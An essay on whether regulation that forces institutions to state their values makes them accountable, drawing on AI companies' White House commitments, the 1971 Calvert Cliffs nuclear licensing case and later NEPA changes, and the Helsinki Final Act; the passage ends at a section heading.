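# How regulating powerful AI affects the accountability and stated values of institutions

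## What it means to hold an institution to its stated values

When governments regulate a powerful technology, they have to put principles in writing, and so do the companies they regulate and the courts that settle the disputes. These stated values are the principles, commitments and limits that an institution declares in its laws, policies, court papers or company documents. They give outsiders something to judge the institution by, though outsiders can't always do so. In July 2023, for example, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to protect the weights of their unreleased models, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues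 (2025) scored the 16 companies' disclosures through the end of 2024 on 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the commitments. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no sufficient public documentation, so a zero did not prove that a company had broken its promise. Except in the one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any. Some of them may guard their weights well without disclosing how. The public could not find out, because the White House had created no mechanism for monitoring the promises, and the companies did not have to account to anyone for the values they had declared.

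### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

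Bovens uses "may" deliberately, because the possibility of consequences, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. A consequence can be a fine or a criminal penalty, but also a minister's resignation or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose it. An ombudsman who finds waste, for example, usually has to leave the consequences to parliament. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, since an institution can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. Consultation does not meet it either, because it gathers opinions before a decision and involves no judgement afterwards.

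The White House commitments meet only part of this test. Bovens allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, and he counts bad publicity as a consequence. On a generous reading, Wang and colleagues acted as a weak forum, because they passed judgement and a low score could embarrass a company. But they could not make Apple, which came last with 13%, answer a question.

People also use "accountability" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality people admire in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. Either can exist without the other, since a candid company may answer to nobody and a reluctant one may still have to reply.

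Accountability also depends heavily on whose standard the forum applies. An outside standard is a rule or principle that others use to judge an institution and that the institution cannot change alone. A statute is an outside standard for the agency that administers it, but a company's mission statement is an outside standard for the company only if a law or contract penalizes departures from it.

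### How regulation makes institutions state their values

Few institutions volunteer statements precise enough for a critic to use against them. Regulation extracts such statements in four main ways.

The simplest way for regulation to hold an institution to its stated values is to impose a duty to publish. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify the most important parameters they use to rank content. A platform that ranks posts by expected viewing time must therefore say so, which shows its users what it cares about. California's SB 53 similarly requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test for severe risks and what they will do when a test finds them.

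A duty to give reasons goes further because it applies to a decision that somebody can challenge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and to contest it. Public agencies have stricter duties under administrative law. An agency must write down its reasons, and a court compares them with the statute and can send the decision back. A US appeals court did this to the nuclear regulator in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case. American courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later.

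Laws against misleading statements don't require a company to describe its privacy or safety practices. But if it chooses to advertise them, a regulator, and sometimes a customer or an investor, can challenge whether the advertisement is true. This makes a voluntary promise a legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

Finally, a buyer or an alliance can attach conditions to something the institution wants. In 2024 the White House budget office directed federal agencies buying AI to obtain from vendors the information and access they needed to evaluate a system's effects on the public's rights and safety. In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) treat this purchasing policy as one of the Biden administration's main tools. Treaty organisations can put the same kind of pressure on states. Jon Elster,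 a political theorist, notes in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that Romania removed illiberal provisions from the first draft of its post-communist constitution after strong pressure from the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation it joined in 1993.

All of this depends on somebody noticing a choice that needs explaining. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that this is less likely with AI, because engineers in private firms make the detailed decisions about how a system behaves, and private firms often go on running the system even when a government uses it. How many errors to tolerate, and who should bear them, is a public question. A government rule that settled it would come with published reasons and a chance to object, but an engineer may settle it in software with a threshold or a default setting, which then goes unnoticed as a technical detail.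 Customers make further choices when they configure the system, and others arise while it runs, so a single disclosure at launch will miss some of them.

They propose making the political content of a design visible early enough for people to argue about it. The US Census Bureau did something like this when it adopted differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual. More noise gives more privacy but less accurate figures. The bureau released demonstration data produced under different versions of the system, so people who rely on the census could see how each would change their numbers. Mulligan served in the White House in 2023 and 2024, so the article's favourable view of Biden's policies comes partly from a participant. Before that job, Mulligan and the article's co-author had already made the argument about design in articles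 from 2018 and 2019.

### Five accountability asymmetries

Even a clear public statement may bind only one side. An accountability asymmetry exists when one party must explain itself and face consequences but another with comparable power does not have to. It takes at least five forms.

An exemption is a legal provision that frees an institution, often the state itself, from a rule that binds others. The framers of the Czech constitution of 1992 wrote themselves an unusually strong exemption, under which nobody could prosecute a member of parliament for any offence without parliament's consent. Elster remarks that they were in effect using the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties.

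Under an information asymmetry, a rule still applies, but the forum cannot see whether one party obeys it. Companies that sell facial recognition to governments can use trade secrets and investigative privileges to avoid scrutiny, according to Paul Nemitz, a European Commission adviser whom Veitch (2025) quotes at length in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. Nemitz also describes an enforcement asymmetry, in which the forum can see the breach but lacks the means to act. Large corporations move easily across borders, while the authorities that police them are small, short of money and confined to one sector or territory. Veitch draws a much more pessimistic conclusion, that autonomous AI is moving outside the categories of legal and illegal altogether. Even if that proves right about the systems, it does not apply to the companies, which remain legal persons. Veitch himself says that when firms scrape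 copyrighted work for training data, their conduct is either lawful or not.

Deference means that a court accepts another body's judgement instead of deciding the matter afresh. It is asymmetric when only one side benefits. For example, a judge may treat an employer's anti-discrimination policy as a sign that the employer did not discriminate, while the employee has to prove every step of their case.

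The last form is control over the wording of the standard. Hadfield and Clark explain that under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask private standards bodies to write the technical detail, and a company that follows the resulting standard counts as complying with the Act. Firms with a say in those bodies help write the standards they are later judged against. Governments likewise control their own declarations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 stated that Americans' privacy and civil liberties must be protected as AI advances, and the Trump administration revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

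### Two rival predictions

Social scientists disagree about whether a statement will affect what an institution does if the institution made it only because it had to.

Elster thinks that having to justify a position in public constrains even insincere speakers. Large parties want majority voting because it gives them more seats, but they argue for it in the name of stable government, while small parties argue for proportional voting in the name of democracy. Neither could persuade anyone by citing its own interest. In a 2000 essay, Elster calls this pressure "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Damele's *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates* applies the phrase to the making of Italy's post-war constitution. Speakers who invoke a principle in public find it hard to abandon when it becomes inconvenient, because audiences distrust people who pick their principles case by case. Elster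 does not think all such talk is a disguise, because nobody would gain anything by appealing to the public interest if nobody cared about it.

His historical evidence is a comparison of two assemblies. The framers of the US Constitution met in secret in 1787, and the notes of their debates contain both excellent reasoning and hard bargaining. The French assembly of 1789 met in public, and its speakers always argued in terms of the public interest. Many of them also voted against their own convictions. Radical delegates had insisted on roll-call votes, which let people identify opponents and circulate their names in Paris. The resulting fear helped defeat both a second chamber and an absolute veto for the king. Publicity did change conduct, but this required identifying delegates and credibly threatening them, so "civilizing" is too favorable a word for its effect. Elster himself blames public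 debate for grandstanding and stubbornness.

Vague wording lets an institution profess a value without acting on it. Italy's Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to make marriage indissoluble, and the Communists refused. They settled on describing the family as a "natural society", which, as Damele shows, each side could interpret as it liked. The White House commitments contained several similarly vague principles, such as a general undertaking to empower trust and safety teams.

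The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had reached a bleaker view in the 1970s. They argued that schools, hospitals and firms survive partly by looking the way society expects, so they adopt the expected departments, procedures and vocabulary. Where these interfere with daily work, the organisation decouples the two, keeping its declared policy for show while doing something different in practice. Decoupling need not involve fraud, and the staff may be doing their best. But it gives the organisation a reason to avoid inspection, which would expose the gap, and outside bodies are often content not to look closely.

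The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left it unclear what an employer had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies, but often gave the new offices no power to change anything, a practice known as symbolic compliance. In *When organizations rule*, the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman, with Krieger and other colleagues, found that organisations came to accept such structures as signs of compliance, and that judges then did the same. They call this process legal endogeneity. It is a problem for anyone who relies on outside standards, because the regulated organisations end up supplying the content of the rule.

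*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred fairness from the mere presence of a policy or office. The effect was strongest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. This correlation leaves some room for the reverse explanation, that judges who had already decided for the employer cited the policy as a convenient reason.

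### What evidence would separate them

Both theories predict that institutions under pressure will adopt the approved language, so a new policy or a fine speech does not favor either one. The useful evidence is how they then act. Elster's prediction gains support when an institution with an obvious selfish motive acts against its own interests because its earlier statements left it no decent alternative. Decoupling gains support when an institution has the policy but continues its old practice and resists inspection.

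In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Two years later he asked the Senate for a single "light touch" federal framework. Mulligan and Bamberger record a similar change among industry leaders generally. Altman may have changed his mind, as people should be free to do. But no forum could make him reconcile the two positions, so the pressure for consistency that Elster describes seems to have been slight.

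Research on AI companies has not yet settled whether their promises change their behaviour. The six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The promises may have changed what these companies did, or the companies that already did most of what was promised may have been the readiest to sign. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend follow-up reports showing what a company did that it would not have done anyway. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) interprets the patchy record as the outcome its economic model predicts when outsiders have weak rights to audit. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of empirical research, says only that symbolic compliance may already be emerging.

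Compliance can produce documents that change nothing even when everyone acts in good faith, a possibility that neither theory dwells on. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed a team working through the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Some requirements matched what the team already did, so compliance meant writing it down. The resulting documents were accurate but changed nothing. Other requirements seemed remote from the work. For instance, the team used models that other companies had trained, and struggled to see what the rules on data governance required of it. With these requirements, there was a real risk that the team would produce empty paperwork simply because it was unsure what the law required.

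The most helpful clue comes from older research on employment, which Krieger and colleagues summarise. They report that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, whereas structures with tangible goals, for which the employer would have to answer, increased their numbers in management. Federal compliance agreements with hiring targets and timetables were one example. Both predictions may therefore be right under different conditions, with Elster's more likely to hold when a commitment is precise and there is a real prospect of consequences. Scholars have not fully worked out those conditions. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book on civil rights law, lists the question of when symbolic structures might be effective as one for future research.

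Three questions therefore apply to any institution that regulation has pushed to state its values, whether a nuclear regulator in 1971 or an AI company in 2026. What did it have to state? Who could judge it, and with what consequences? Did its conduct change? The third is usually the hardest to answer, because it requires a comparison with what the institution would have done anyway, and the institution tends to hold the evidence.

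## The nuclear regulator that was made to apply environmental law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to license the plants and protect the public from them. *History*, an official account by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the aim as safety without requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry.

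Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, shows that the AEC did not always do what the industry wanted. Its staff annoyed utilities by keeping reactors out of big cities, for instance. But the commission also withheld an updated study of severe reactor accidents, and then denied its existence, because it feared the results would turn people against nuclear power. The AEC answered mainly to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had real power over it but was pressing for more nuclear power. Walker wrote as the NRC's historian, with access to all the relevant files and, by Walker's own account, complete independence.

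Until 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) considered only the radiation hazards of a nuclear plant. It said it had no authority over other damage, such as the effect of warm cooling water on rivers and bays, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1969. The AEC could no longer make that argument after the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) took effect on January 1, 1970.

Section 101 of NEPA declares a policy that the federal government will use "all practicable means" to protect the environment, consistent with other essential national concerns. Section 102 sets out what every federal agency must do to carry out that policy. Before a major action that significantly affects the environment, such as licensing a reactor, the responsible official must write a detailed statement, now known as an environmental impact statement. The statement must cover the expected damage, the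 alternatives and any resources the project would irreversibly commit. The official must also consult agencies with relevant expertise and make the statement public. Senator Henry Jackson, the law's main sponsor, called these duties "action-forcing" and said that without them section 101 would be only lofty declarations.

### The commission writes its own rules

In February 1970 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, argued for making reactor owners observe federal and state environmental standards, partly because he thought it was right and partly because he expected someone would otherwise force the AEC to do it. That October the AEC's general counsel warned that a court would probably find the draft rules too weak. Of the four options the staff offered, the commissioners rejected the weakest, which would have kept environmental statements out of licensing hearings, and the strongest, which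 would have made the AEC examine water pollution for itself. The staff had listed a lower risk of losing in court among the advantages of the option the commissioners chose. The threat of a court ruling therefore influenced the AEC before any court had ruled, but the AEC went only about as far as it thought it had to.

According to Walker, the commissioners held back mainly because they feared delay. The average review of a construction permit had already grown from about ten months in 1967 to eighteen in 1970, and they believed the country was running short of electricity. They also sincerely thought nuclear plants were cleaner than the coal plants they would replace. The commission issued its final rules in December 1970, and the general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that NEPA created, called them by far the best policy statement any agency had issued.

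Three environmental groups disagreed and took the AEC to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Two were national organizations, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation. The third, the Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Committee, had formed in response to two reactors that Baltimore Gas and Electric was building on Chesapeake Bay, about 45 miles from Washington.

### Calvert Cliffs, rule by rule

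The court ruled unanimously against the AEC on July 23, 1971. Representative John Dingell had the opinion, by Judge J. Skelly Wright, printed in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1971) a week later. The AEC argued that NEPA was vague and left agencies much discretion. Wright accepted this for section 101, which refers to "practicable" means. But section 102 applies "to the fullest extent possible", and the members of Congress who wrote that phrase had said that no agency should use it to avoid compliance. Only a clear conflict with another statute, not inconvenience, delay or expense, could excuse an agency from complying.

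Under the first disputed rule, the hearing boards were to ignore environmental issues unless a party or the staff raised them. These boards reviewed the staff's work on every reactor application, even when nobody opposed it. NEPA requires the detailed statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's review, and the AEC argued that it met this requirement because the papers traveled with the application. Wright replied that this "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act", since Congress could hardly have wanted officials to pass the statement along unread. The boards already checked whether the staff had reviewed other matters adequately, he reasoned, so they could do the same for environmental issues. He also thought it unrealistic to expect that an opponent with enough information, energy and money would always turn up, so the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and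 wait for one.

Another rule barred the boards from considering non-radiation environmental issues in any hearing announced before March 4, 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect. The AEC wanted an orderly transition, pointed out that the law contained no timetable, and warned of a national power crisis. Judge Wright called the delay "shocking". He reasoned that a law with an effective date and no timetable applies at once, and that the boards were already used to weighing health and safety. He accepted that an urgent need for electricity might justify a strict time limit in a particular case, but not a blanket ban.

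Under the third rule, if a state or federal agency certified that a plant would meet its limits on something like water pollution, the AEC would not look further. The AEC defended this by citing those agencies' expertise and section 104 of NEPA, which preserves an agency's duties under other laws. Wright answered that a plant can do serious damage without exceeding a legal limit, and that the agency that sets the limit never weighs that damage against the plant's benefits. Only the AEC, which decided on the whole project, could make that comparison.

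This was the least secure part of the opinion. Senator Jackson had told the Senate that the licensing agency would not need a detailed statement on water quality once a state had certified the plant. Wright conceded that such remarks went further than the court's reading, but held that the statute's plain words outweighed them. In 1972 Congress partly sided with the AEC by barring agencies from using NEPA to review or tighten pollution limits set under the Clean Water Act.

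The last rule covered plants like Calvert Cliffs, for which the AEC had granted a construction permit before it considered the wider environment. The owner would file a report and the staff would draft a statement, but the AEC would not order any changes based on them until the finished plant needed an operating license. This was close to textbook decoupling, because the documents had no effect on the plant while it was being built. The AEC again argued that changes would cause delay, and relied on the word "practicable". Wright answered that the word appeared in section 101 and did not weaken the duties in section 102. By the time a plant was complete, changing it might cost so much that the hearing would become "a hollow exercise". He concluded that the AEC should seriously consider pausing construction and adding new equipment.

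The court sent the AEC's rules back for rewriting but did not order it to refuse a license or stop work at any site. It said that judges had to overturn a decision if the agency had not weighed the environment in good faith in that particular case. If the agency had done so, judges probably could not overturn the decision on its merits unless the balance of costs and benefits was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as a warning to all federal agencies that NEPA would require major changes in how they made decisions.

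### How much the ruling changed

The AEC announced on August 26, 1971 that it would not appeal, and it published new rules within six weeks of the decision. The rules required its staff to assess each plant independently and weigh its environmental harm against its benefits. Applicants had to discuss the effects of possible accidents, which the AEC sorted into nine classes. The AEC had complied with the ruling, but its rules let applicants leave out class nine, the accidents that people feared most. These were worse than the plant's design allowed for, and the AEC considered them too improbable to include. The NRC reversed that policy in 1980, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

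The ruling affected 60 licensing cases involving 83 reactors. The AEC's director of regulation, Harold Price, hoped 60 extra staff could limit the delay to six months, while others expected up to a year. According to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the halt lasted eighteen months. In April 1972, however, the court denied a request to halt work on one plant until the environmental review was complete, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1972).

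The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, restated its role in a speech to the industry at Bal Harbour, Florida, on October 20, 1971. He said the AEC would keep developing nuclear technology but would not solve the industry's commercial problems. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost* quotes him as saying that its role was "primarily to perform as a referee serving the public interest". Judge Wright had just criticized the AEC for behaving like an umpire, because he wanted it to look for environmental problems without waiting for a complaint. By "referee", Schlesinger meant that the AEC should stop favoring the industry.

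On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the AEC into two agencies. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and development. Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy.

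The ruling caused the AEC to rewrite its rules, since it had just finished the old ones and had no plan to replace them. The ruling also caused most of the sudden delay, though review times were already rising. Walker partly blames the AEC's resistance and thinks full compliance from the start would have been less disruptive. The Army Corps of Engineers, another agency with projects to build, had accepted NEPA much more willingly.

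The ruling had less to do with the change in leadership. President Nixon announced Schlesinger's appointment as chairman two days before the court ruled, and Schlesinger already wanted the AEC to take environmental concerns more seriously. The AEC chose not to appeal partly for that reason and partly because it was unlikely to win. But the ruling did give Schlesinger a reason to act and perhaps some political cover, since he told the industry at Bal Harbour that the AEC would carry it out.

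Calvert Cliffs played an even smaller part in the break-up of the AEC. By 1971 the agency was also in trouble over emergency cooling systems, radiation limits and a plan to bury waste in Kansas, and the hearings on emergency cooling lasted until July 1973. The Arab oil embargo that autumn made energy research urgent. The U.S. Senate report on the reorganization bill gave two purposes for it, to bring scattered energy research together and to strengthen nuclear regulation. Calvert Cliffs was relevant to the second because it showed publicly how the urge to promote nuclear power had shaped the AEC's reading of the law. But the case was one of several embarrassments for the agency, and Congress might well have split it up anyway.

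### Courts can ask for reasons but not for good choices

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), another case about nuclear licenses, the Supreme Court narrowed what judges could demand of agencies. The AEC had adopted a general rule on the environmental effects of reactor waste, and the D.C. Circuit had struck down part of it because the hearings had not tested the evidence thoroughly enough. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that judges could not invent procedures beyond those Congress required and that NEPA's demands on agencies were "essentially procedural". It also held that opponents of two reactors in Michigan should have explained more clearly why the AEC ought to consider energy conservation as an alternative. This is in tension with Wright's view that the agency had to look for problems itself. In 1989 the Court added that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

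*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) went further. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The D.C. Circuit found the Board's environmental review too narrow, partly because it had not properly examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court held that the Board did not have to study projects separate in time and place from the railway, and that the lower court should have given the Board substantial deference. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the governing principle of such cases "can be stated in a word: Deference" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency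 Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025).

According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, a project does not necessarily lose its approval while the agency repairs a faulty review. The justices disagreed about how new the ruling was. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed only with the result, thought it followed "inexorably from our precedent". The law firm Fredrikson expects lower courts to disagree too. An agency must still consider the environmental effects of its decision and explain itself, but a challenger now has to show that the agency was unreasonable, and the agency largely decides how far its inquiry should reach.

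### Paperwork, delay and better decisions

*Seven County* reflects an old complaint that NEPA produces long documents and long delays without improving decisions. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality reported that agencies took four and a half years on average to finish an impact statement, and that final statements averaged more than 600 pages. The contents of these statements have also been disappointing. In 1987 Paul Culhane and colleagues compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what later happened. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to the actual outcome, and many of the others avoided error only by being vague.

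Defenders reply that these figures describe a small minority of cases, because most federal actions need only a brief review or none. In a 2020 study of 1,499 court cases, John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that opponents challenge about one NEPA decision in 450. But that average includes many routine decisions that no one would challenge. In 2024, the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permitting, studied appeals decided over the previous decade. Agencies won about 80% of them, but the average case ended more than four years after the agency's approval. Even a failed lawsuit can delay a developer for years, and an agency that expects to be sued has good reason to pad its documents.

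It is harder to tell whether the decisions get better. The political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), and found that the environmental specialists they hired gained some influence over projects, helped by outside groups that could sue the agencies. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued in 2002 that much of NEPA's effect never appears in an impact statement. Agencies often add safeguards to a project so that its effects fall below the level that requires a full statement. This changes what agencies do, but they seldom check afterwards whether the safeguards worked.

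The Calvert Cliffs plant shows how hard it is to measure the benefit. Before the ruling, a commission appointed by Maryland's governor and a separate study by the Maryland Academy of Sciences both concluded that the plant was unlikely to do major harm to the bay. The impact statement reached much the same conclusion, and the first reactor received its license in 1974. Nobody could have been certain of the answer beforehand, and a rule that applied only to harmful plants would need someone to identify them first, though a critic could still call the review a waste of time. The research supports the modest claim that a duty to give reasons changes some decisions when the agency has experts and outsiders can sue. It doesn't show that the improvement is worth the delay, mainly because researchers can count months and pages much more easily than damage that never happened.

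### Nuclear licensing since 2025

The federal government has largely accepted the complaint about delay. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law to speed up nuclear licensing, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. This requirement brings back a little of the AEC's double task. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, and several changes to its environmental reviews followed in 2026.

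The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May 15, deletes a list of required environmental findings that the AEC adopted in 1972 in response to the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The official presiding over a reactor hearing had to make these findings, which included whether the staff's review was adequate and how the costs and benefits balanced. The NRC reasons that the court required only equal treatment for environmental and other issues, so rules that no longer specify safety findings for these hearings need not specify environmental ones.

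The opinion gives this argument some support, since Wright compared the boards' environmental work with their other duties. But he also based the ruling on the words "to the fullest extent possible", and wanted an independent check on the staff at every important stage. The NRC still has the boards treat environmental issues the same way as other issues, but it no longer guarantees that check. It says that its review of applications will stay the same, and opponents can still raise environmental issues in a contested hearing. For uncontested applications, though, the new rule leaves more to the staff, as the AEC had wanted in 1970. The NRC classed the change as procedural and adopted it without inviting public comment.

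Other rules reduce the work that goes into each review. The NRC's *Categorical Exclusions From Environmental Review* (2026) widens the list of actions that need no environmental assessment because they do not significantly affect the environment. *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes another rule, in effect since May 26, 2026. Applicants for new reactors can now rely on general findings for many issues and study only the remaining ones at their own site. This may avoid much repetition, but the general findings will have to fit the sites, because Wright's central demand was for a separate judgment in each case.

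A broader proposal followed on July 7, 2026. It would limit reviews to effects within the NRC's authority, set deadlines and page limits, and let applicants prepare the environmental documents themselves, according to *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026). Applicants wrote environmental reports in 1970 too, but the AEC's staff then had to write its own statement. Under Congress's 2023 amendments to NEPA, the agency must still evaluate an applicant's document independently and take responsibility for it. If the proposal becomes final, the rigor of a review will depend heavily on how closely the NRC's staff question the applicant's document, and after *Seven County* a court is unlikely to scrutinize the staff's work very closely.

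## The Helsinki Final Act and governments that signed human rights promises

The court in the Calvert Cliffs case could order the AEC to rewrite its rules. A government seldom faces such direct enforcement when it breaks a promise to other governments about how it treats its own citizens. On August 1, 1975, the leaders of 35 states made such promises by signing the Helsinki Final Act, which no court could enforce. Within two years the Soviet Union was arresting people who had asked it to keep its promises, yet some scholars credit the Act with helping to end communist rule in Europe.

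The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) ended two years of negotiations in Helsinki and Geneva. According to Schlager Group's *Helsinki Final Act*, the document runs to 58 pages in English, and the United States, Canada and nearly every European state signed it, though Albania and Andorra did not. It opens with ten principles for relations between states and also covers trade, science, travel, family reunification and journalists' working conditions.

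The signatories promised in Principle VI not to intervene in each other's internal affairs. In Principle VII, they promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights. The two promises were in tension, because a government accused by another of jailing its critics could reply that this was an internal affair. That reading of Principle VI would have exempted every signatory from Principle VII.

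### Why the Soviet government signed

The Soviet government had been asking for a European security conference since 1954, mainly because it wanted the West to accept the borders left by the Second World War. Macmillan's *Human Rights Under the Helsinki Accords*, a textbook extract, says East bloc leaders were pleased that the West had finally accepted those borders and were ready to recognize a long list of rights in the same document.

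The West conceded less than this suggests. Principle I allowed states to change borders peacefully and by agreement, which kept German reunification possible. The United States also continued to reject the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Many Americans still thought President Ford had made a bad bargain, and the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn attacked it as a betrayal of Eastern Europe.

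Some members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling body, worried about the human rights clauses. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the ambassador in Washington, recalled in *In Confidence* (1995) how the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, reassured them. Gromyko argued that the borders mattered most and that the government would decide for itself what to do about human rights, because "We are masters in our own house."

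It was a reasonable guess. The Final Act created no court and was not a treaty, and its closing clauses made it ineligible for registration as one with the United Nations. Even binding law had done little to constrain the Soviet government. In 1973 the government had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has a monitoring committee but, like the Council of Europe's recent AI convention, no court of its own.

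### Citizens who took the text literally

The Final Act required every signatory to publish it and make it widely known. According to World History Commons, a teaching site, each East European country published it, and in the Soviet Union the full text appeared in the party newspaper *Pravda*. Soviet citizens could then quote a promise that their leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had signed.

On May 12, 1976, the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. They collected complaints from around the country, wrote them up as numbered reports and tried to send them to all 35 governments. The first report concerned Mustafa Dzhemilev, an imprisoned campaigner for the Crimean Tatars. Later ones dealt with prison conditions, disconnected telephones and the confinement of dissidents in psychiatric hospitals. The group issued 195 reports in six years, and people in Ukraine, Lithuania,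 Georgia and Armenia set up their own groups. The groups couldn't force the Soviet government to do anything, but they could give foreign governments evidence that Soviet officials would have preferred to hide.

For about a decade, the most visible effect of the promise in the Soviet Union was that people went to prison for citing it. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and in May 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation. Another founder, Anatoly Shcharansky, received thirteen years. By 1981 every member of the Ukrainian group was in prison or exile, and in September 1982 the few members of the Moscow group still free announced that it was closing.

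In October 1976 Czechoslovakia's government published the UN's two human rights covenants in the official collection of laws. In January 1977 about 240 people, including the playwright Václav Havel, signed Charter 77, which compared the covenants and the Helsinki promises with what the authorities did. It cited people who had lost their jobs for their opinions and children kept out of higher education because of their parents' views. The signatories offered the government a dialogue, and it responded with interrogations, dismissals and a press campaign. The philosopher Jan Patočka, one of the Charter's three spokesmen, died that March after a long interrogation.

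In Washington, Representative Millicent Fenwick, who had met Orlov in Moscow in 1975, proposed a commission to monitor the signatories' conduct. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, did not want Congress taking part in diplomacy, but Ford signed the bill in June 1976. The US Helsinki Commission, made up mostly of members of Congress, translated and published the Moscow group's reports. A private organization, Helsinki Watch, followed in 1978 and later became part of Human Rights Watch.

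### Meetings at which governments had to answer

The Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings to discuss how the signatories were carrying it out. At the first, in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978, the American delegate Arthur Goldberg named individual prisoners, which broke with diplomatic custom and annoyed some of America's allies. Soviet delegates objected that he was interfering in Soviet internal affairs. Every decision needed consensus, so they could keep human rights out of the closing document, which was completed two months before Orlov's trial began.

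The meetings became harder to ignore. More Western governments raised individual cases at the Madrid meeting of 1980 to 1983. At the Vienna meeting of 1986 to 1989, the signatories agreed to answer one another's questions about human rights cases. This agreement came close to accountability in Bovens's sense.

The Vienna meeting also gave the West something to bargain with. The Soviet government, by then led by Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to hold a human rights conference in Moscow. The American and British governments would agree only if it took steps such as freeing political prisoners and letting more people emigrate. During the talks, the Soviet government released hundreds of prisoners and stopped jamming Western radio stations. Gorbachev had other reasons for doing this, but the meeting gave him a reason not to delay. At the Moscow conference in 1991, the states declared human rights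 commitments a matter of "direct and legitimate concern to all participating States", which ruled out the old defense based on Principle VI.

### The same text applied to the West

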